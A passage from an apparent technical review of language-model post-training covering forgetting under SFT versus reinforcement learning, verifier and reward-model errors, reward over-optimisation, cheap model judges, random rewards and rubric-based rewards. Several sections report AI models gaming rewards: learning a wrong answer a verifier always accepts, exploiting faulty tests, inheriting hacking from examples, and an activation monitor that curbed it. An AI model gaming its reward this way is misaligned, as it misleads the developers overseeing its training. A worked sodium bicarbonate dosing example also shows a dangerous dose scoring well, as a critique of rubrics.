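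Researchers trained Mistral-7B on a mixture of short mathematics solutions and ordinary conversations, and compared it with a version trained on the conversations alone. They included the conversations because Zhou and colleagues found that models trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples in the last stage of training could stop understanding other instructions. Adding the mathematics solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 40.7 to 72.4 per cent, but the model did worse on six of the eight general tests. A version that learned to write its solutions partly as code also did worse on six.

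Training on long solutions, by contrast, improved scores outside mathematics. LIMO is a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on only 817 mathematics examples with long, self-checking reasoning. It scored 10.2 per cent higher than the original model on GPQA and 11.8 per cent higher on LogiQA, a logic test. Its answers in other subjects also became longer, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as a habit of careful reasoning carrying over from mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved on general reasoning.

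The results for LIMO help explain why researchers disagree about SFT. In Huan's comparison, LIMO has an index of +17 for other reasoning tasks but −7 for tasks that need little reasoning. Long deliberation can help a model answer a difficult science question but interfere with following a simple formatting instruction. All eight of Zhou's general tests involve reasoning, so they would not detect this interference.

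Continued pretraining on mathematical text had mixed results. DeepSeekMath did better than its counterpart not trained on this text on six of the eight general tests, but Rho-Math did better than its counterpart on only four. These results don't support a simple rule that training on more mathematics makes a model better at reasoning.

### Why a model's own answers may cause less forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. Reinforcement learning used a pass/fail reward with no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including IFEval, programming and general knowledge.

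Since learning rates and other settings affect how much a model forgets, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of learning and retention that each method achieved. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the six tests. SFT models that learned the new task equally well forgot much more, especially after training on mathematics. The researchers found the same pattern in a model that controls a robot arm, which they trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

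Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the old model. Many distributions give only correct answers, and the one closest to the old model, π₀, keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Its distance is

$$\min_{q\ \text{always correct}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \pi_0(\text{correct})$$

In the geometry example, the old model gives solution A with probability 0.30 and solution B with probability 0.03. Three models that are always correct have these distances.

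| Answers after training | KL divergence from the old model |
|---|---|
| A and B in their old proportions | 1.11 |
| Only A | 1.20 |
| Only B | 3.51 |

If the teacher in SFT always gives B, training pulls the model towards the most distant of the three. In reinforcement learning, the model mostly samples A, so training mostly reinforces what it already did.

A model that gives only A is almost as close to the old model as possible, even though it has lost B. This is how RLVR can narrow a model's range of solutions to a problem while leaving its other abilities largely intact.

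Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass/fail reward reaches the closest correct distribution. They acknowledge that the proof assumes a type of model that neural networks generally don't match. The proof also describes training in rounds, each fitting the correct answers from the previous round almost exactly. Sinha and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient steps can drift towards A, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

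### How well distance predicts forgetting

Repeating reinforcement learning hundreds of times on a language model takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task. A small network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit with the same parity (even or odd). For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on those pictures.

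The KL divergence from the old network to the new one, measured only on the digit task, predicted forgetting very well. A fitted curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and results from both SFT and reinforcement learning fell on it. Measures of how much the network's parameters had changed predicted forgetting much less well, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58.

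The researchers also used the toy task to test the explanation directly. They calculated the correct labels that would keep the network closest to its old answers, then used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. When they used SFT to train a network on the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, the two had the same balance of learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the network learned than on the training algorithm.

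The R² was lower for language models, at 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy. They don't explain why a larger change on the new task damages old abilities, and they leave open whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting because it trains on the model's own current answers, not because it discourages wrong ones. In a test on the chemistry questions, a method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used both good and bad answers from other models caused about as much as SFT.

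Changes in the form of answers probably don't account for all the forgetting in SFT. The researchers compared how the model represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, which didn't require it to answer anything. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56. However, similar measures of internal change predicted forgetting poorly in the toy task, so a change in representations doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability.

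### A weaker correlation and another explanation

Chen and colleagues found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on following instructions, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested it on the other tasks, on MATH and on two safety tests. In the table, the loss is the average fall in accuracy on tasks outside the training task, so a negative loss is an improvement.

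| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

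SFT on Countdown also lowered the larger Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, the chat test, from 41.6 per cent to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0 per cent. Losing every comparison suggests that the SFT model no longer gave chat answers to ordinary requests.

The relationship between distance and forgetting was weaker here. Across models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss on other tasks. Its square is 0.27, but that isn't directly comparable with the 0.71 from Shenfeld and colleagues, because they fitted a curve and a correlation measures how well a straight line fits.

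Combining tasks also makes the correlation harder to interpret. After SFT on its own answers, the smallest Llama model lost 35 points with a divergence of 39 when trained on general knowledge, but only 25 points with a divergence of 797 when trained on Countdown. The divergence may be useful for comparing training runs on the same task, but much less useful across tasks.

The results of SFT on a model's own answers are hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained the model on them for two passes. For each prompt, these answers come from the distribution that the theory identifies as the correct one closest to the original model. Even so, the small Llama model's general knowledge score fell by 35 points, compared with 29 after SFT on another model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

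After training on its own answers, the model had a divergence of 39, about ten times that of the GRPO model. It ended up much further from the old model than its training data was. Repeated training on a small, fixed set of answers may have made those answers too likely. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced the forgetting by having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. This takes less computation than generating answers for every update, and the resulting models matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no loss on other tasks.

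*Retaining by Doing* attributes the advantage to the direction of KL divergence that each method minimises. SFT minimises forward KL to the ideal answers, so it has to spread probability over everything the teacher writes. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL to its ideal result, so it can shift probability towards the new task without disturbing the rest of the distribution.

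A simulation represents old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. If the model has only one curve, training with reverse KL loses slightly more of the overlap with old knowledge (0.70) than training with forward KL (0.64). If the model has two curves, one for each task, training with forward KL loses 0.12 and training with reverse KL loses almost nothing. Reverse KL also causes forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does.

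The simulation gives an intuition but not a full explanation. Reverse KL needs a definite target, which the KL penalty provides. But removing the penalty barely changed forgetting, except when the Llama models were trained on instructions. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection that bell curves are less flexible than a language model also applies here. The evidence that training on fresh answers from the model itself reduces forgetting is stronger than the evidence for either explanation of why.

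### A narrow loss in vision-language models

Phan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost perceptual ability after about 100 updates on visual reasoning problems with no KL penalty. Nine benchmark scores after training show that the loss was narrow.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LISA (finding a described object in an image) | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | 39.5 | 38.6 |
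| VizWiz (questions from blind people about photographs) | 50.8 | 62.5 |
| MMBench (general questions about images) | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 61.7 | 65.5 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 9.5 | 24.9 |
| MathVerse (visual mathematics) | 26.3 | 40.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 25.6 | 33.9 |

Seven of the nine scores rose, and the average went from 46.4 to 52.9. The model got clearly worse only at finding objects. Calling this a loss of "perception" is too broad, because the model improved on questions about photographs, which also require perception.

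Long reasoning may be a poor fit for finding objects. In another run, Phan and colleagues rewarded the model for showing reasoning on this task, and its reasoning shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen or fewer. They conclude that the task doesn't need explicit reasoning and that encouraging it can be harmful. That would be consistent with the losses that SFT on long reasoning caused in simple language tasks, but they didn't test whether long reasoning caused the fall on LISA.

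A model can also score badly on a test because of the form of its answers, even if it still has the ability being tested. Vision-R1-7B, a public reasoning model trained from the same original, scored 0 per cent on AI2D, where the original scored 67.6 per cent. Even random guesses at the multiple-choice questions would sometimes be right, so a loss of knowledge about diagrams is unlikely to explain the score by itself.

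### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare different things. Phan's model got worse on LISA, but its average score rose, as did that of Huan's model. Reinforcement learning can therefore preserve most of a model's abilities and still harm one that matters to a particular user.

The experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are better evidence on retention because they began with instruction-tuned models, which had less to gain from learning the expected form of an answer. Even in these experiments, a lower score doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability. *Retaining by Doing* cites Kotha and colleagues (2024), who argue that a fine-tuned model sometimes misidentifies the task and that a carefully chosen prompt can recover the old behaviour.

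A KL penalty can't explain why one model lost an ability and the other seemed not to, because Huan and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both trained without one. Such a penalty also measures change only on the training prompts, and Phan and colleagues point out that this gives no guarantee for other prompts. Their point is compatible with the finding that divergence on the new task usually predicts forgetting.

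The experiment tested a penalty only in combination with replay, which mixes examples of general tasks into the training. Replay alone kept the LISA score at 65.2. Adding the penalty left it at 65.1 and lowered the MMMU-Pro score from 31.9 to 29.6. The penalty therefore gave no extra protection on LISA when added to replay, but the experiment doesn't show what it would do by itself.

The length of training probably matters too. Phan's model fell behind only after a period of training, and a longer run gives a model more opportunity to drift. Although Huan's model trained for 140 updates, more than the 100 or so after which the perception loss appeared, the two counts aren't directly comparable because an update can cover any number of prompts. Huan's run made about one and a half passes through the problems, Shenfeld and colleagues used one pass for reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues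 used two. Their results are therefore weak evidence that a model would keep its abilities through the much longer runs that some developers use.

All three also used pass/fail rewards for correct answers or successful actions. The alignment tax appeared in training with reward models, whose scores can favour a new style of answer on every kind of prompt. None of these experiments compared a reward model with a verifier on the same prompts, so they can't show how much of the tax came from the reward and how much from the training itself.

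## How errors in the reward reach the model

A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative), for example because of unusual notation, or accept a wrong one (a false positive). The effect of these errors on training depends on whether they are random or systematic. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it is equally likely for every correct answer, or for every wrong one. A systematic error depends on a property of the question or the answer, such as its format, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

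### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts each correct answer with probability a and each wrong one with probability b. If a model is right a share r of the time, its expected reward is

$$ar + b(1-r) = b + (a-b)\,r$$

As long as a, the average reward for a correct answer, is greater than b, the average reward for a wrong one, a more accurate model still receives more reward on average. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the gap between the two rewards is 0.7, compared with 1 without errors.

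Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO. On average, the advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by

$$\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = b + (a-b)\,r$$

where q is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. For a model that is right a quarter of the time, the difference is 2.31 with a perfect verifier and 1.45 with the one in the example. The average update points in the right direction but is only 63 per cent as strong.

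If a equals b, the model drifts, and if a is less than b, it learns to give wrong answers. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, accuracy rose when a was greater than b and fell when it was less, as predicted. They conclude that as long as a is greater than b, noise changes how fast a model learns but not what it eventually learns.

That conclusion assumes unlimited training. In the same theory, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier, where t is the number of updates, but only in proportion to 1/t with false negatives. Reducing the remaining errors to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many updates instead of ten times as many. Real training runs stop long before that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Rad's models scored 20.8 without noise. With a − b at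 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP programming problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a group of answers. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a reversal rate p the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one. Compared with training without errors, the average score was within one point at a rate of 20 per cent, two points lower at 30 per cent, and much lower from 40 per cent. The measurements are imprecise because the 95 per cent interval at the 20 per cent rate runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

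Errors scattered within a group did more harm than errors that reversed the whole group. At an error rate of 10 per cent, reversing whole groups left the final score at 0.883, compared with 0.884 without errors, while reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.852. One likely reason is the way GRPO rescales scores. If all eight answers to a problem are correct and the verifier rejects one by chance, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, although all eight are equally correct. Reversing all eight results keeps the scores equal, so it causes no update.

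Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH500 with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of questions, close to the 75.9 per cent it reached without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, although a − b is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Developers who know a and b can remove random error on average by replacing the verifier's result v with (v − b)/(a − b). In the example, a pass then counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29, so correct answers average 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this correction, so developers have to apply it after that step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a variant that needs only the false-negative rate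 was more stable under heavy noise. They estimate that rate during training by giving rejected answers a second check.

### Why a model learns a wrong answer that always passes

An average error rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose a model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, makes one particular mistake 2 per cent of the time and gives other wrong answers the rest of the time. Suppose also that the verifier is perfect except that it always accepts that mistake. It then accepts only 2.5 per cent of all wrong answers, so a − b is 0.975.

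The mistake that the verifier accepts earns the same reward and advantage as a correct answer. In the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, the correct answers and the mistake keep their ratio of 10 to 1 while the other answers nearly vanish, so the model makes the mistake 9 per cent of the time. The verifier now accepts almost every wrong answer, although the verifier itself has not changed.

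Adding a small random error makes this much worse. If the verifier also rejects 10 per cent of correct answers at random, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and the mistake earns 1. The mistake's share rises to 21 per cent with β at 0.1, and to more than 99.9 per cent with β at 0.01. Hard problems have a similar effect. If a model solves a problem in 60 per cent of genuine attempts, a genuine attempt earns 0.6 on average, while the mistake always earns 1.

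Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with a perfect verifier and with verifiers that each had one deliberate error. With the perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 20 to 90 per cent.

| Deliberate error | Effect on true accuracy |
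|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejecting correct answers in a common format | Slower rise to a similar level |
| Rejecting all answers in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepting answers close to the right number | Rise that stops early |
| Accepting close answers on one side only | Worse than accepting both sides |
| Accepting any answer that contains a certain word | Early stop or collapse, depending on the word |

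A reward that rejected every English answer rejected almost all of Qwen's answers at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model can learn to avoid a systematic false negative because a correct answer in another form still earns the reward.

False positives create no such pressure to improve. A verifier that accepted answers close to the right number was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all the answers in a group then scored the same, and learning stalled. Accepting close answers on only one side of the right number led to fewer false positives at the start but a worse final result, apparently because it taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

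To explain why some words caused a collapse and others didn't, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the answers containing a pattern t really were:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here S_t is the set of sampled answers that contain the pattern, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. Rewarding a word that usually appeared with sound reasoning only stopped progress early, but rewarding one that appeared in answers where the model made up the result reduced accuracy almost to zero. Patterns that were both rare and associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before the model could learn to use them.

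Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to keep the model improving when learning would otherwise have stopped early. Preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps, and even then the model usually kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning. The errors were artificial and the task was simple, so the experiment is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often such failures occur in practice.

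### Errors in real checks and answer keys

Programs that compare answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers in which 38.5 per cent were correct. On MATH500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so a − b, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones, was about 0.90. A model judge in the same study rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, so a − b was about 0.50.

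Unit tests more often err by accepting programs that fail on cases the tests don't cover. These errors don't necessarily harm training. In a study of MBPP that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points and accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The reward overstated the model's progress, but over 800 steps the model did not learn to rely on the gaps in the tests.

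Wrong answer keys are harder to correct because every answer to the question is scored against the same wrong standard. For *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 examples from the Bird database questions by hand and had to correct 62 per cent of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 per cent less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

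In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on answer keys made entirely of wrong answers it had given earlier. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys and solved fewer problems than the base model when both had several attempts. Such keys reward mistakes the model already tends to make. The correction for known error rates helped little because it treats the errors as random.

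### Over-optimising a reward model

The same difference between random and systematic error applies to reward models, although they assign graded scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic account of what happens when a language model is trained too hard against an imperfect reward model.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and then served as the proxy reward. As optimisation against the proxy continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

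Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the score under best-of-n sampling and under reinforcement learning is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In these formulas, α describes the early gain and β the later damage. This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.3, the gold score would peak when the proxy chose the best of about 43 answers, and the whole gain would be gone by about 180,000 answers. The best-of-n formula, fitted to results with up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

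Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty made training stop at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

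Random error can't fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. A fall requires errors that violate these assumptions, such as a consistent preference for some feature of the answers.

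Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods like DPO. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization in these methods and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law, which includes the amount of preference data, accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. All these studies use models in place of human judges, so real human judgements, with their own biases and disagreements, could give different curves.

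### Cheap verifiers and agreement with a reference judge

A natural way to choose a model judge is to pick the candidate that agrees most often with a stronger judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this works, using over 11,000 GPU-hours of training. The tasks came from HealthBench (medicine) and PRBench (finance and law). Each task has a rubric, and the judge decides which of its criteria an answer meets.

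One study screened 52 judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three expensive reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the results.

Training with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, as the judge produced scores that averaged 0.010 below those from the best judge in each setting, on a scale where 1 is full marks. It achieved 95 per cent of the available improvement and cut the estimated grading cost by 98.8 per cent compared with the reference judges. Choosing the cheapest judge that agreed with the reference at least 80 per cent of the time cut the cost by 99.7 per cent, but the average gap grew to 0.027. On one HealthBench test, the gap was 0.062, and the model gained less than half of the available improvement.

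Plesner and colleagues never trained a model with the expensive reference judges, so nobody knows whether saving money on judges made the models worse. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so another developer could not have identified it from the screening test alone.

Agreement with the reference judges was a poor guide to the best choice. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench. F₁ measures this agreement on which criteria an answer meets, and 1 is perfect.

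| Training judge | F₁ | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| None (starting model) | – | 0.33 |

Several differences between agreement and reward could explain this. One is that F₁ counts every criterion equally, but the reward gives some criteria more points. For example, a rubric might have one criterion worth 10 points and nine worth 1 point each, with half the answers meeting any given criterion. A judge that always accepts the 10-point criterion and is right about the rest agrees with the reference on 95 per cent of decisions. A judge that always accepts four of the 1-point criteria and is right about the rest agrees on only 80 per cent. Yet the first judge awards 10 of the 19 available points regardless of the answer,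 while the second does this with only four.

If a judge gives every answer in a group two points too many, agreement falls but GRPO's advantages stay the same. A wrong decision about one answer can change which answer training reinforces.

Finally, the agreement test used a fixed set of answers, so it would miss any reward hacking that developed during training. Such hacking could explain the poor result with Qwen3 8B as judge, though Plesner and colleagues did not establish the cause. The result can't be due only to the judge being the same model as the one in training, because the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models also fell far below their starting scores with this judge.

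The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since the researchers did not repeat the runs in a controlled way. Agreement still helped identify the weakest judge, LFM2 24B, which left the smallest trained model with a score of 0.03. Some results could also look better than they should if the training and reference judges share preferences. In the finance and law runs, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to almost the 5,000-token limit, and the added length might be useful detail or padding that the judges liked.

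### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve even when its rewards had no connection to correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. This is surprising because a equals b when rewards are random, and the theory then predicts no systematic learning.

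Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training. One explanation is that the model had already seen MATH500, an older test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8 per cent.

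Part of the gain may come from learning the expected form of an answer. *Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* found that the official chat template greatly reduced the Qwen base models' scores, so a comparison that uses it can underestimate the model's ability before training. Shao and colleagues instead suspected GRPO's clipping rule, which may favour answers to which the model already assigns high probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation (2025)* argues that clipping mainly changes how random the answers are, and disputes that its own training data overlapped with Qwen's.

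Zhu and Kang re-examined a related claim, that a model learns almost as well from incorrect answer keys as from correct ones. At least 16.4 per cent of the supposedly incorrect answers in that experiment could have been correct, so Zhu and Kang removed those answers. Training on the remaining wrong answers did no better than rewarding the required answer format alone. Training on keys made of random numbers left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's. This is consistent with the result for random rewards, because a random key systematically penalises correct answers, whereas a coin toss gives every answer the same chance of reward.

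Memorised test questions can't explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains with OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. They took one checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining and another from slightly later, after training on 5 billion tokens of more selective data. They then trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

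When the answers came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. When they came from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. In each case the answers and rewards were the same for both models, so something in the later checkpoint must have made it easier to improve. Individual runs varied greatly, and in the best one the later checkpoint rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent.

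The prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one run of a still later checkpoint rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. Random rewards seem able to bring out an ability the model already has when the prompt indicates the relevant task. They are therefore a useful baseline for any claim about a better reward, particularly since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used Qwen.

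### How the effects spread and what limits them

Errors in a reward can affect a model's performance on tasks the reward does not score. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi attribute to Cai and colleagues, training Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with uncorrected verifier errors reduced its accuracy on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9 per cent.

A model can also learn reward hacking from another model's answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first trained on example answers, of which only 1.2 per cent contained hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of the eight models that did not train on those examples also learned to hack, but their true performance stopped improving rather than collapsing. Llama-3.1-8B did not learn to hack, even after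 training on the examples. The hacking in these experiments consisted of exploiting faulty tests, and the results don't show that learning to do this makes a model dishonest or harmful in other ways.

Filtering the examples by whether they solved the task, rather than by their score, prevented the inherited hacking. In a separate evaluation of agents that use software tools, stricter grading programs reduced exploitation from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without lowering task success.

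Another experiment monitored the model's internal activity for a pattern associated with hacking and reduced the advantage of answers that showed it. The rate of hacking fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent, and the share of programming problems the model solved rose from 1.2 to 12.0 per cent. Suppressing the pattern while the model generated answers, without changing the training, left the hacking rate at 72.3 per cent.

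## Reward signals for tasks without a programmatic check

Reward models can score poems and medical advice, which no program can check, but a model trained heavily against them learns to exploit their errors. Researchers have tried to improve reward models by splitting the judgement into smaller ones, by letting the judge reason before scoring or the model reason before answering, and by adding a second signal that is harder to exploit.

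### Rubrics graded by a model

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The writing model saw a reference answer and turned it into criteria, 7.5 per question on average. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the share of the available points:

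$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If the only criterion is that the answer matches a key, the formula gives the ordinary pass/fail reward of RLVR.

One of the medical questions gives a patient's weight and blood results and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The table applies the rubric for this question to two invented answers. One correctly calculates 780 mEq and recommends the full dose. The other recommends 150 mEq and briefly explains why a partial dose is safer.

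| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula (essential) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Explains the partial correction (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation (important) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data (important) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Interprets the blood result (optional) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
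| Avoids the risk of overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores slightly higher because a weighted sum lets several small merits offset a harmful recommendation. The criterion about showing the calculation also mentions noting the safer dose, so a strict judge would withhold its 0.7 points and lower the dangerous answer's reward to 0.38. Training could therefore reinforce either answer, depending on how the judge reads that criterion.

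Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but a developer can no longer see how much each criterion counted.

Partial credit gives GRPO more to learn from. If all 16 sampled answers recommend the wrong dose, a pass/fail check gives no training signal, but a rubric can still rank them. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the rubric's weighted sum gives the same score to two answers that meet the same criteria, as a verifier does with two correct answers.

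Minor criteria can have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak. In the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that misses only the optional criterion scores 0.057 points lower than a complete answer. With β at 0.01, ideal training would multiply the odds of the complete answer over the incomplete one by nearly 300, which makes the optional criterion almost compulsory.

To compare rewards, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others.

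| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no other help | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics raised the score by 12 points over the judge's unaided score, but showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric raised it by almost 8. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than the judge with a reference answer, although the difference is 0.3 points. Differences this small mean little, because what appears to be the same rubric setup scored 35.9 per cent in this comparison and 37.2 per cent in another.

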